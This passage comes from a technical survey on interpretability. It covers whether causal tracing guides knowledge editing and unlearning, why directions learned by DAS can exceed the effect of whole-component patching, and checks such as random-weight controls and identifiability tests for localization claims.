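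The heads chosen by probing still had a small advantage when the model ranked given answers instead of writing its own. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may affect what the model "knows" more than what it writes, but they don't consider this rigorous evidence.

The blog version of *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* distinguishes a weak and a strong sense of "localization". In the weak sense, a behaviour is localized wherever an edit can change it, so every successful edit proves localization by definition. In the strong sense, the location must be unique or at least necessary. Someone would need to establish this before monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few attention heads. Wang and Veitch see no useful intermediate sense in which a behaviour could be localized to a place that is no better than a random one.

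They conclude that edits alone cannot provide evidence that any behaviour is localized. Their example shows that a successful edit at a chosen place is not enough to establish localization, but chosen places might still beat random ones for other behaviours, or by a stricter measure of success.

### Does localization help to choose a layer?

Researchers who only want edits to work can try every layer. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, did this in three models with R-ROME, a more stable variant of ROME. They compared the best layer for each fact with the best fixed layer for a whole dataset. The gap was widest on WikiBio, a dataset of biographies, in two of the models. The table gives the average rewrite accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

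| Model | Best layer for each fact | Best fixed layer | Layer chosen by causal tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.890 | 0.826 | 0.689 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.930 | 0.854 | 0.682 |

The first column is an upper limit because each fact's layer was chosen after the results were known. Choosing a layer for each fact could therefore have raised the score by at most 0.08 over a fixed layer. Choosing layers by causal tracing lowered the score by 0.14 in one model and 0.17 in the other. On CounterFact the possible gain was even smaller, since a fixed layer in GPT-2 XL scored 0.987 and the best layer for each fact scored 1.000.

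These results support Hase and colleagues' practical advice. WikiBio is a harder test of it because edits there fail often enough for the choice of layer to matter, and Gemma3-12B is newer and larger than either model Hase and colleagues tested. Datta and colleagues instead choose a layer by computing gradients for the old and new answers, which worked better than tracing and required no trial edits. The gradients measure how strongly the answers respond to changes in a layer's weights, which is more relevant to editing than where the activations carry the fact.

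Causal tracing can also give different layers for the same fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in", and to layer 12 with a third wording. The first two prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so a left-to-right model computes the same activations at those tokens. The shift from layer 16 to layer 20 must therefore come from the later words or from the noise that tracing adds.

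Average tracing effects sometimes closely match average edit success across layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared the two in models that fill in masked tokens and found a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked far beyond the layers with strong tracing effects. Two other localization methods gave results similar to tracing in both models, so the mismatch in Dream doesn't seem specific to tracing. The researchers chose where to edit by testing edits directly.

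Editing research still presents tracing as a first step, though sometimes with a qualification. *EngramEdit* (2026) describes tracing as a way to identify the layer to edit or to motivate a fixed choice.

### Edits that last

A model that gives the new answer to the edited prompt may still contain the old one. Researchers who work on *unlearning*, the removal of particular knowledge from a model, therefore also check whether the old answer comes back when they change the format of the question or train the model further. These tests are harder to pass than getting a high rewrite score, and localization has done better on them.

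*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of choosing where to edit. Causal tracing and similar methods rank parts of the model by their effect on the output. Guo and colleagues expected this ranking to favour parts that turn a recalled fact into an answer, so that editing them would leave the fact itself intact. They instead look for the MLP layers that add the fact to the representation of the subject.

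For a dataset of 1,567 athletes, they trained probes to predict each athlete's sport and selected the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. For CounterFact, they first found the components that write the answer directly into the output, and then the MLP layers that contribute most through those components. They fine-tuned only the selected parts of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

The researchers edited models to change the sport they associated with selected athletes. On multiple-choice questions, models edited in the fact-lookup layers gave the new answer more than 40% more often than models whose edits were guided by other localization methods. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The retrained models recovered about 20% of the old answers when the edits had been made to the lookup layers,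 and as much as 63% when the edits had been guided by causal tracing.

Guo and colleagues include the comparison that Wang and Veitch call for, which many editing studies lack. They also edited random components, random MLP layers, all the MLP layers and the whole model, and edits to the lookup layers were still the most robust. They matched the number of trainable weights across the lookup layers, the places chosen by tracing and the random selections.

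The advantage was clearer in some tasks than in others. When the researchers changed the sport of every athlete in one category, most methods did about equally well. The relearning result comes from a single task because in the others the old answers came back either too easily or hardly at all, regardless of which parts they edited.

Guo and colleagues confirm Hase and colleagues' doubts about causal tracing, since edits guided by such methods were often no better than updating the whole model. But they call the overall relationship between localization and editing "more nuanced". Hase and colleagues tested whether an edit takes hold on the edited prompt and its paraphrases, and it usually does. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that where the edit is made matters more for how thoroughly it replaces the old fact than for whether it takes hold.

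Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether unlearning requires changing specific weights. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, concluded from controlled experiments that effective unlearning does not depend on changing one particular set of weights. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, identified vectors in the weights of two models that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed the knowledge when the model answered. Directly removing the vectors erased the knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts. The findings are compatible if many different changes can suppress an answer but fewer can erase the underlying knowledge.

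### Facts planted in known weights

All these studies had to infer where the model stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) instead chose the location in advance. They continued training two OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, on the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Training on text about a group could change only that group's weights.

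They then tried to make the models forget three of the groups and scored each unlearning method on how well it targeted the right weights. A score of 0.5 means the method's changes did not distinguish the right weights from the others, and 1 means they separated them perfectly. For comparison, they also ran a simple method for which they specified the weights to change.

In the smaller model, with email addresses, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515 and the informed method scored 0.915. SimNPO still suppressed the addresses almost as well as the informed method. Because the researchers knew where the model stored the addresses, this is the most direct evidence that a change can succeed without targeting the place where the information is stored.

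The difference appeared when they tried to recover the addresses. They trained each model to answer questions about other people's details, then queried it 200 times about each of 100 people it was supposed to have forgotten. The informed method leaked the fewest addresses, while AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME and MEMIT, leaked many. But for phone and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the informed method did, so precise targeting is not always necessary for a lasting result.

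The planted facts also differ from ordinary ones in a way that matters for causal tracing. Boglioni and colleagues scattered each group's weights at random, so every eligible layer contains about the same share of them, and no method could have gained by choosing one layer over another. They took AlphaEdit's layers from earlier work and didn't run tracing. They also accept that models trained in the usual way may not store memories so locally.

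Knowing where a fact is stored can therefore help to remove it, but outside such an experiment someone first has to find it. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) locates its target using activation patching on 128 contrasting prompts, then changes only the 1% of weights with the highest scores. It reports that this makes an unwanted capability harder to recover with the fine-tuning attack it tested. Attributing that protection to the choice of location would also require evidence that changing a random 1% of the weights protects less.

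## How can a learned effect be checked against what the network does by itself?

Researchers can compare the effect of patching a learned direction with the effect of patching the whole component at the same place. Patching the whole component requires no training, so it shows what the component passes on to the rest of the network. The MLP direction in GPT-2 small did badly in this comparison because its effect was larger than the whole component's, but the same was true of the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how a direction can have a larger effect than the whole component, and they measured how often this happens in fourteen models. They conclude that the excess comes largely from the objective used to train the direction, so a larger effect alone is not stronger evidence.

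### Why a part can exceed the whole

As before, Δ is the source activation minus the base activation, and w is the gradient of the output. To first order, which means ignoring any curvature in how the output responds, patching along a direction d of length 1 changes the output by

(w·d)(d·Δ).

Patching the whole activation changes the output by w·Δ. If we split the activation into perpendicular directions, the effects of patching each one separately add up to w·Δ. Patching some of these directions therefore changes the output more than patching all of them exactly when patching the rest would move the output the opposite way.

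Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and its values on the two inputs differ by 4 in the first coordinate and 0 in the second, so Δ = (4, 0). The output rises by 3 for each unit of the first coordinate and by 4 for each unit of the second, so w = (3, 4).

| What we patch | How the activation moves | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | (4, 0) | 12 |
| The first coordinate | (4, 0) | 12 |
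| The direction (2, 1)/√5 | (3.2, 1.6) | 16 |
| The direction (−1, 2)/√5 | (0.8, −1.6) | −4 |

The first coordinate contains everything that distinguishes the inputs, and patching it has the same effect as patching the whole vector. Patching along (2, 1)/√5 has a larger effect only because it also changes the second coordinate, where the inputs don't differ. Patching along the last direction changes the second coordinate by the same amount the opposite way, which is why its effect is negative.

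If the output responded only to the second coordinate, patching the full activation would not change the output, but patching a direction that mixes the two coordinates still would, as in the earlier toy MLP layer. Patching such a direction can therefore produce an effect when patching the full activation produces none, or a larger effect than full patching does.

### What the training objective rewards

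The usual DAS loss is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the patched model gives the intended answer. This loss keeps falling as p rises. If the unpatched model gives that answer a probability of 0.8 on the source input, a patch that reproduces this has a loss of 0.22. A patch that raises the probability to 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, so training moves toward the second patch, even though the model by itself only reaches 0.8.

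Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to first order, an objective that always rewards a larger average effect selects the direction with the largest one. When every pair of prompts contrasts the same two answers, the gradients just before the output nearly share one direction. The largest effect is then

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole, where θ is the angle between that shared direction and the average change in the activation. In the invented example, cos θ is 0.6 and the formula gives 1.33, which is 16/12. In their models the median angle was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives about 3.3.

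Averaging over many pairs can give a different result if the pairs need different directions. In IOI with twenty names, no single direction matched the effect of the whole in any model, but 16-dimensional subspaces exceeded it.

### Results just before the output

The experiments used 90 tasks from published sources, including the 29 tasks of CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate linguistic features, and tasks about sentiment, facts and indirect object identification (IOI). The models have between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the log odds of the source prompt's answer over the base prompt's answer, and expressed each effect as a multiple of T, the change from replacing the whole prompt.

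They began with the residual stream at the last token after the last layer. The prediction depends on nothing else, so patching this whole state has an effect of exactly T. They then trained single directions there with DAS, from the same starting points but with different objectives:

| Objective | Typical effect of the learned direction |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.64 to 3.00 T, depending on the model |
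| Squared distance from T on each pair | within about 3% of T |
| CDAS | 0.91 to 1.06 T, depending on the model |

With cross-entropy as the objective, the effect was above T in 1,103 of the 1,168 model-task combinations. The network limits how large an effect any direction can have, and how much of that range DAS uses depends on the objective.

Bao and colleagues (2026) proposed CDAS because they think maximizing an answer's probability encourages overfitting. CDAS uses the same patch as DAS but trains it to match the source run's probabilities for every possible next token. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the effect of CDAS was usually close to T but ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 times T in individual cases.

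They also tested other explanations for the excess, including overfitting to the training prompts. On IOI templates that DAS had not seen, the effect in the two-name task was still above T in all 13 cases. Testing on held-out prompts removes only the excess that is specific to the training examples, not the excess from a direction that pushes too far on every input. When the test prompts differed more from the training prompts, the excess often disappeared. For example, a sentiment direction trained on film reviews had a median effect of 0.83 T on other templates.

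Another possibility is that the rest of the state contains a second feature that counteracts the first. CausalGym's agreement tasks change the noun as well as its number, for example from "senators" to "minister", and changing the noun might reduce the effect of patching the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed, cross-entropy DAS still typically reached 1.20 to 2.14 T, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 T before.

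The excess does not shrink as models grow, either. In each of three model families, the effect of cross-entropy DAS was 16% to 29% larger in the largest of three models than in the smallest.

### Results inside the network

When a single token is patched in an earlier layer, other tokens also carry information, so the effect of patching the whole state has to be measured at each place. Tanyel and Ayvaz did this in six models of up to about a billion parameters, at 18,221 places, each being one part of a sentence at one layer. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of these places, or about 90%.

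A place may matter only in combination with another, so they also measured how much each place added when patched together with another part of the sentence. They took the larger of the two values as the reference, and DAS still exceeded it at 15,998 places. At 4,300 places, the learned direction had a significant positive effect and the reference did not. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T, but about one in ten was above 0.43 T.

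Much of the excess depends on changes in attention. A head's attention to an earlier token depends partly on that token's state, and a learned direction can increase this attention even if the natural difference between the inputs would not. When the researchers held all later attention weights at their values from the base run, the total excess fell by 58%, while the total effect of whole-component patching fell by only 10%.

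The learned effects also depended on the objective. Minimizing the squared error from T made them larger than the effects of the whole state, because most places produce only part of T. They came close to the whole state's measured effect when that was the target instead.

Patching along a direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state even when the direction wasn't trained. The average difference between two classes of activations gave 0.88 times the total effect of patching the whole state, and the average gradient gave 0.93 times. The direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times, as expected from the algebra.

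The first-order theory is less accurate inside the network. DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 places, mostly through attention. The comparison with the whole state does not depend on the theory, since both effects are measured by running the model.

### A second look at CausalGym

CausalGym's published scores for DAS are typically two to three times those for patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swaps the token positions of the base and source sentences, an error that affects 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected the error, simpler methods such as the difference of means rose to about the level of whole-component patching. DAS stayed above that level on all 19 tasks in each of the five models they re-ran.

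Nearly all of DAS's lead over whole-state patching was excess, and little of it came from finding better places. Whole-state patching had about the same effect at the places where DAS did best as at the places where whole-state patching itself did best.

This undermines the ranking of methods more than the conclusions about location. For words such as "any", which need a word like "no" earlier in the sentence, CausalGym had inferred the route information takes to the end of the sentence. Whole-component patching supported the same route in the one-billion-parameter model.

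Some published scores above 100% may also be noise. Tigges and colleagues (2024) reported a sentiment direction that scored 109.8% at a site where patching everything must score 100%. The re-run gave 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, which includes 100%.

### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend the following check wherever a researcher reports a learned effect:

1. Patch the whole component at the same place, alone and together with one other part of the sentence. Use the larger contribution as the reference, and report an interval for it.
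2. Divide the learned effect by the reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the choice of direction and don't count it as extra evidence about the place.
3. If the reference is not reliably above zero but the learned effect is, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the place.

The check also includes repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. In total, it needs at most five patched runs per test pair and no gradients.

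The table applies it to a prompt for Qwen2.5-0.5B, "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The patch comes from a negative review. All effects are in units of T.

| Place | Learned effect | Reference | Ratio | Learned effect, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
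| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| The second "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | none | 0.006 |
| Last token, after the last layer | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

"Cherished" at layer 10 would look more important than "sweet" at either layer if we judged by the learned effects alone, but the reference reverses this order. A ratio below 1, as for "sweet" at layer 2, is not evidence against a method, because part of a place's effect may occur only in combination with another place.

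If patching the whole component produces the intended answer on every pair, interchange accuracy is already at its maximum, so it can't show whether a learned patch has a stronger effect than the whole-component patch.

### What this means for the two disputed directions

Both of Makelov and colleagues' directions exceed the reference, but Tanyel and Ayvaz do not conclude that both are illusory. They point out that their check measures the size of an effect, not whether the model represents the variable along that direction. They also leave open whether an effect should be called an illusion or latent causal structure when whole-component patching does not produce it.

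Their third step would rule out using the MLP direction as evidence that the model gets the names' positions from layer 8. The residual direction is still supported, because patching the whole residual stream also has a large effect and the other evidence for the direction does not depend on the size of the patch's effect. But the amount by which the direction's effect exceeds that of the whole stream should not count in its favour. Both comparisons use published averages without intervals.

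The check can miss a spurious direction. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the ratio for the "illusory" direction is exactly 1 unless we leave unit 3 out of the component. The check therefore depends on which units we include in the component, as the row-space test does.

The check can also wrongly flag a subspace when a component carries several variables. In the equality task from the original DAS paper, transferring only the Left variable from (D, D, E, F) to (A, B, C, C) should change the answer from "false" to "true". Patching the whole layer transfers Right as well, so the answer stays "false". Patching a subspace that correctly represented Left would therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole layer.

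Tanyel and Ayvaz mostly avoid this problem because they always test for the source prompt's own answer. In the IOI task, however, the residual stream contains more than the position signal, so either cause could explain the residual direction's excess.

### Does the patched model work in its usual way?

A patch can have an effect of normal size but produce it through units the network doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues construct a network with three hidden units that outputs class A when their sum is positive. Ordinary class-A inputs activate either the first unit or the second, with a sum of 0.25 or 0.5, and class-B inputs activate none of the units. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the class-B inputs gives a sum of 0.5, the same as some ordinary class-A inputs. But the whole sum comes from the third unit, which no ordinary input activates.

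In an extension of this example, the patched network answers A in some contexts and C in others, even though no ordinary input would lead to C in those contexts. Testing the patch in only one context could miss this. Grant and colleagues note that nobody can test every context, so they recommend reporting how far patched activations differ from natural ones, excluding differences in the null space.

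They also tried to reduce these departures from natural activations during training. Their method averages natural activations that have the variable values the patch should produce, and adds a penalty to DAS training when patched activations are far from that average. In the price task from *Interpretability at Scale*, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. On synthetic data, training with only a version of the penalty reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned alignments transferred better to new classes.

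Grant and colleagues caution that a hidden pathway can still be active when departures are smaller. Tanyel and Ayvaz add that a patch along one direction never moves an activation further than the full difference between the two runs, so a hidden pathway can open without an unusually large change.

### Would the method succeed where there is nothing to find?

DAS only rotates the activation space, which assumes that concepts lie along straight lines. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without this restriction, and under certain assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that some activation exists for every possible output. An unrestricted map can then identify the input from its activation and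 change the activation to one that produces the required answer.

Their experiments went beyond the theorem by testing networks that can't do the task. With flexible maps, Pythia language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy on IOI. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the most flexible map was almost perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only at around step 3,000. Linear maps followed the model's own accuracy more closely but sometimes exceeded it, and Sutter and colleagues suggest that these maps may also partly learn the task.

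The flexible maps worked on new prompts but failed on names that were not in the training data. Testing on held-out data can therefore show that a map has memorized its inputs, although it did not remove the excess in DAS.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for making such controls routine. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis linked parts of its brain to the emotions in the photographs. In a similar example from the paper, a probe on the activations of a BERT model with random weights still predicted the sentiment of film reviews with some success.

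To check a learned effect, researchers can run the complete analysis on versions of the network that lack the supposed mechanism and compare the results with those from the real network. With 20 such versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. Some controls take little compute, such as shuffling the labels or giving new random weights to a single block.

What a random control can show depends on which weights are random. A fully random network tests whether training matters at all, while random weights in one block test whether that block's own training matters. Makelov and colleagues used the second kind of control, a random MLP layer, and DAS could succeed there because the rest of the network was trained. In a fully random network, DAS might have failed, which would have made the original direction look well supported.

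### Would another explanation pass the same tests?

In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if the available evidence can determine a single value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply this idea to explanations of neural networks. They trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

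They tested two algorithms for this function, and both matched the network with an interchange accuracy of 1, each at several places in the network. They then started from the network instead of from candidate algorithms, and found many sub-networks that reproduced its output by themselves, each with several consistent interpretations. By these criteria, more than one account fit both what the network computes and where it computes it.

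These networks were tiny, and the search for locations used groups of neurons instead of learned directions, so we can't infer from the results how many explanations would fit a language model. But the results show that a perfect score doesn't necessarily rule out a competing explanation. More data of the same kind won't help if the competing explanations make identical predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends trying other kinds of intervention that could distinguish them, and reporting all the explanations that remain.

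### Checks to ask of a localization claim

Someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour can mostly rely on checking that the change works on new inputs and avoids side effects, but further checks are needed to claim that the model itself stores or computes something at a particular place.

| Question | Result that supports asking it | Limit of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Does patching the whole component have a similar effect? | Tanyel and Ayvaz found larger learned effects at about 90% of places. | Signals that cancel can make the whole look inactive. |
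| What did the training objective reward? | Changing only the objective brought DAS close to T. | A target is useful only if it reflects what the network does at that place. |
| Does the result hold for new names and wordings? | Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps failed on new names. | An effect that is too large on every input will persist. |
| Does the method also succeed with random weights? | Flexible maps reached 100% in random models. | Success there weakens the evidence but does not prove the claim false. |
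| Do other places work as well? | Wang and Veitch found that 5 of 24 random heads were as good as unrestricted training. | A place can be used even if it is not unique. |
| Do patched activations use the usual pathways? | Grant and colleagues' patch worked through a unit that is normally silent. | Some departures are harmless, and nobody can test every context. |
| Do other algorithms or places fit equally well? | Méloux and colleagues found several perfect matches in one network. | An exhaustive search is impossible in a large model. |
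| How uncertain is the measured effect? | The interval for the sentiment direction included 100%. | An interval does not reveal a systematic error. |
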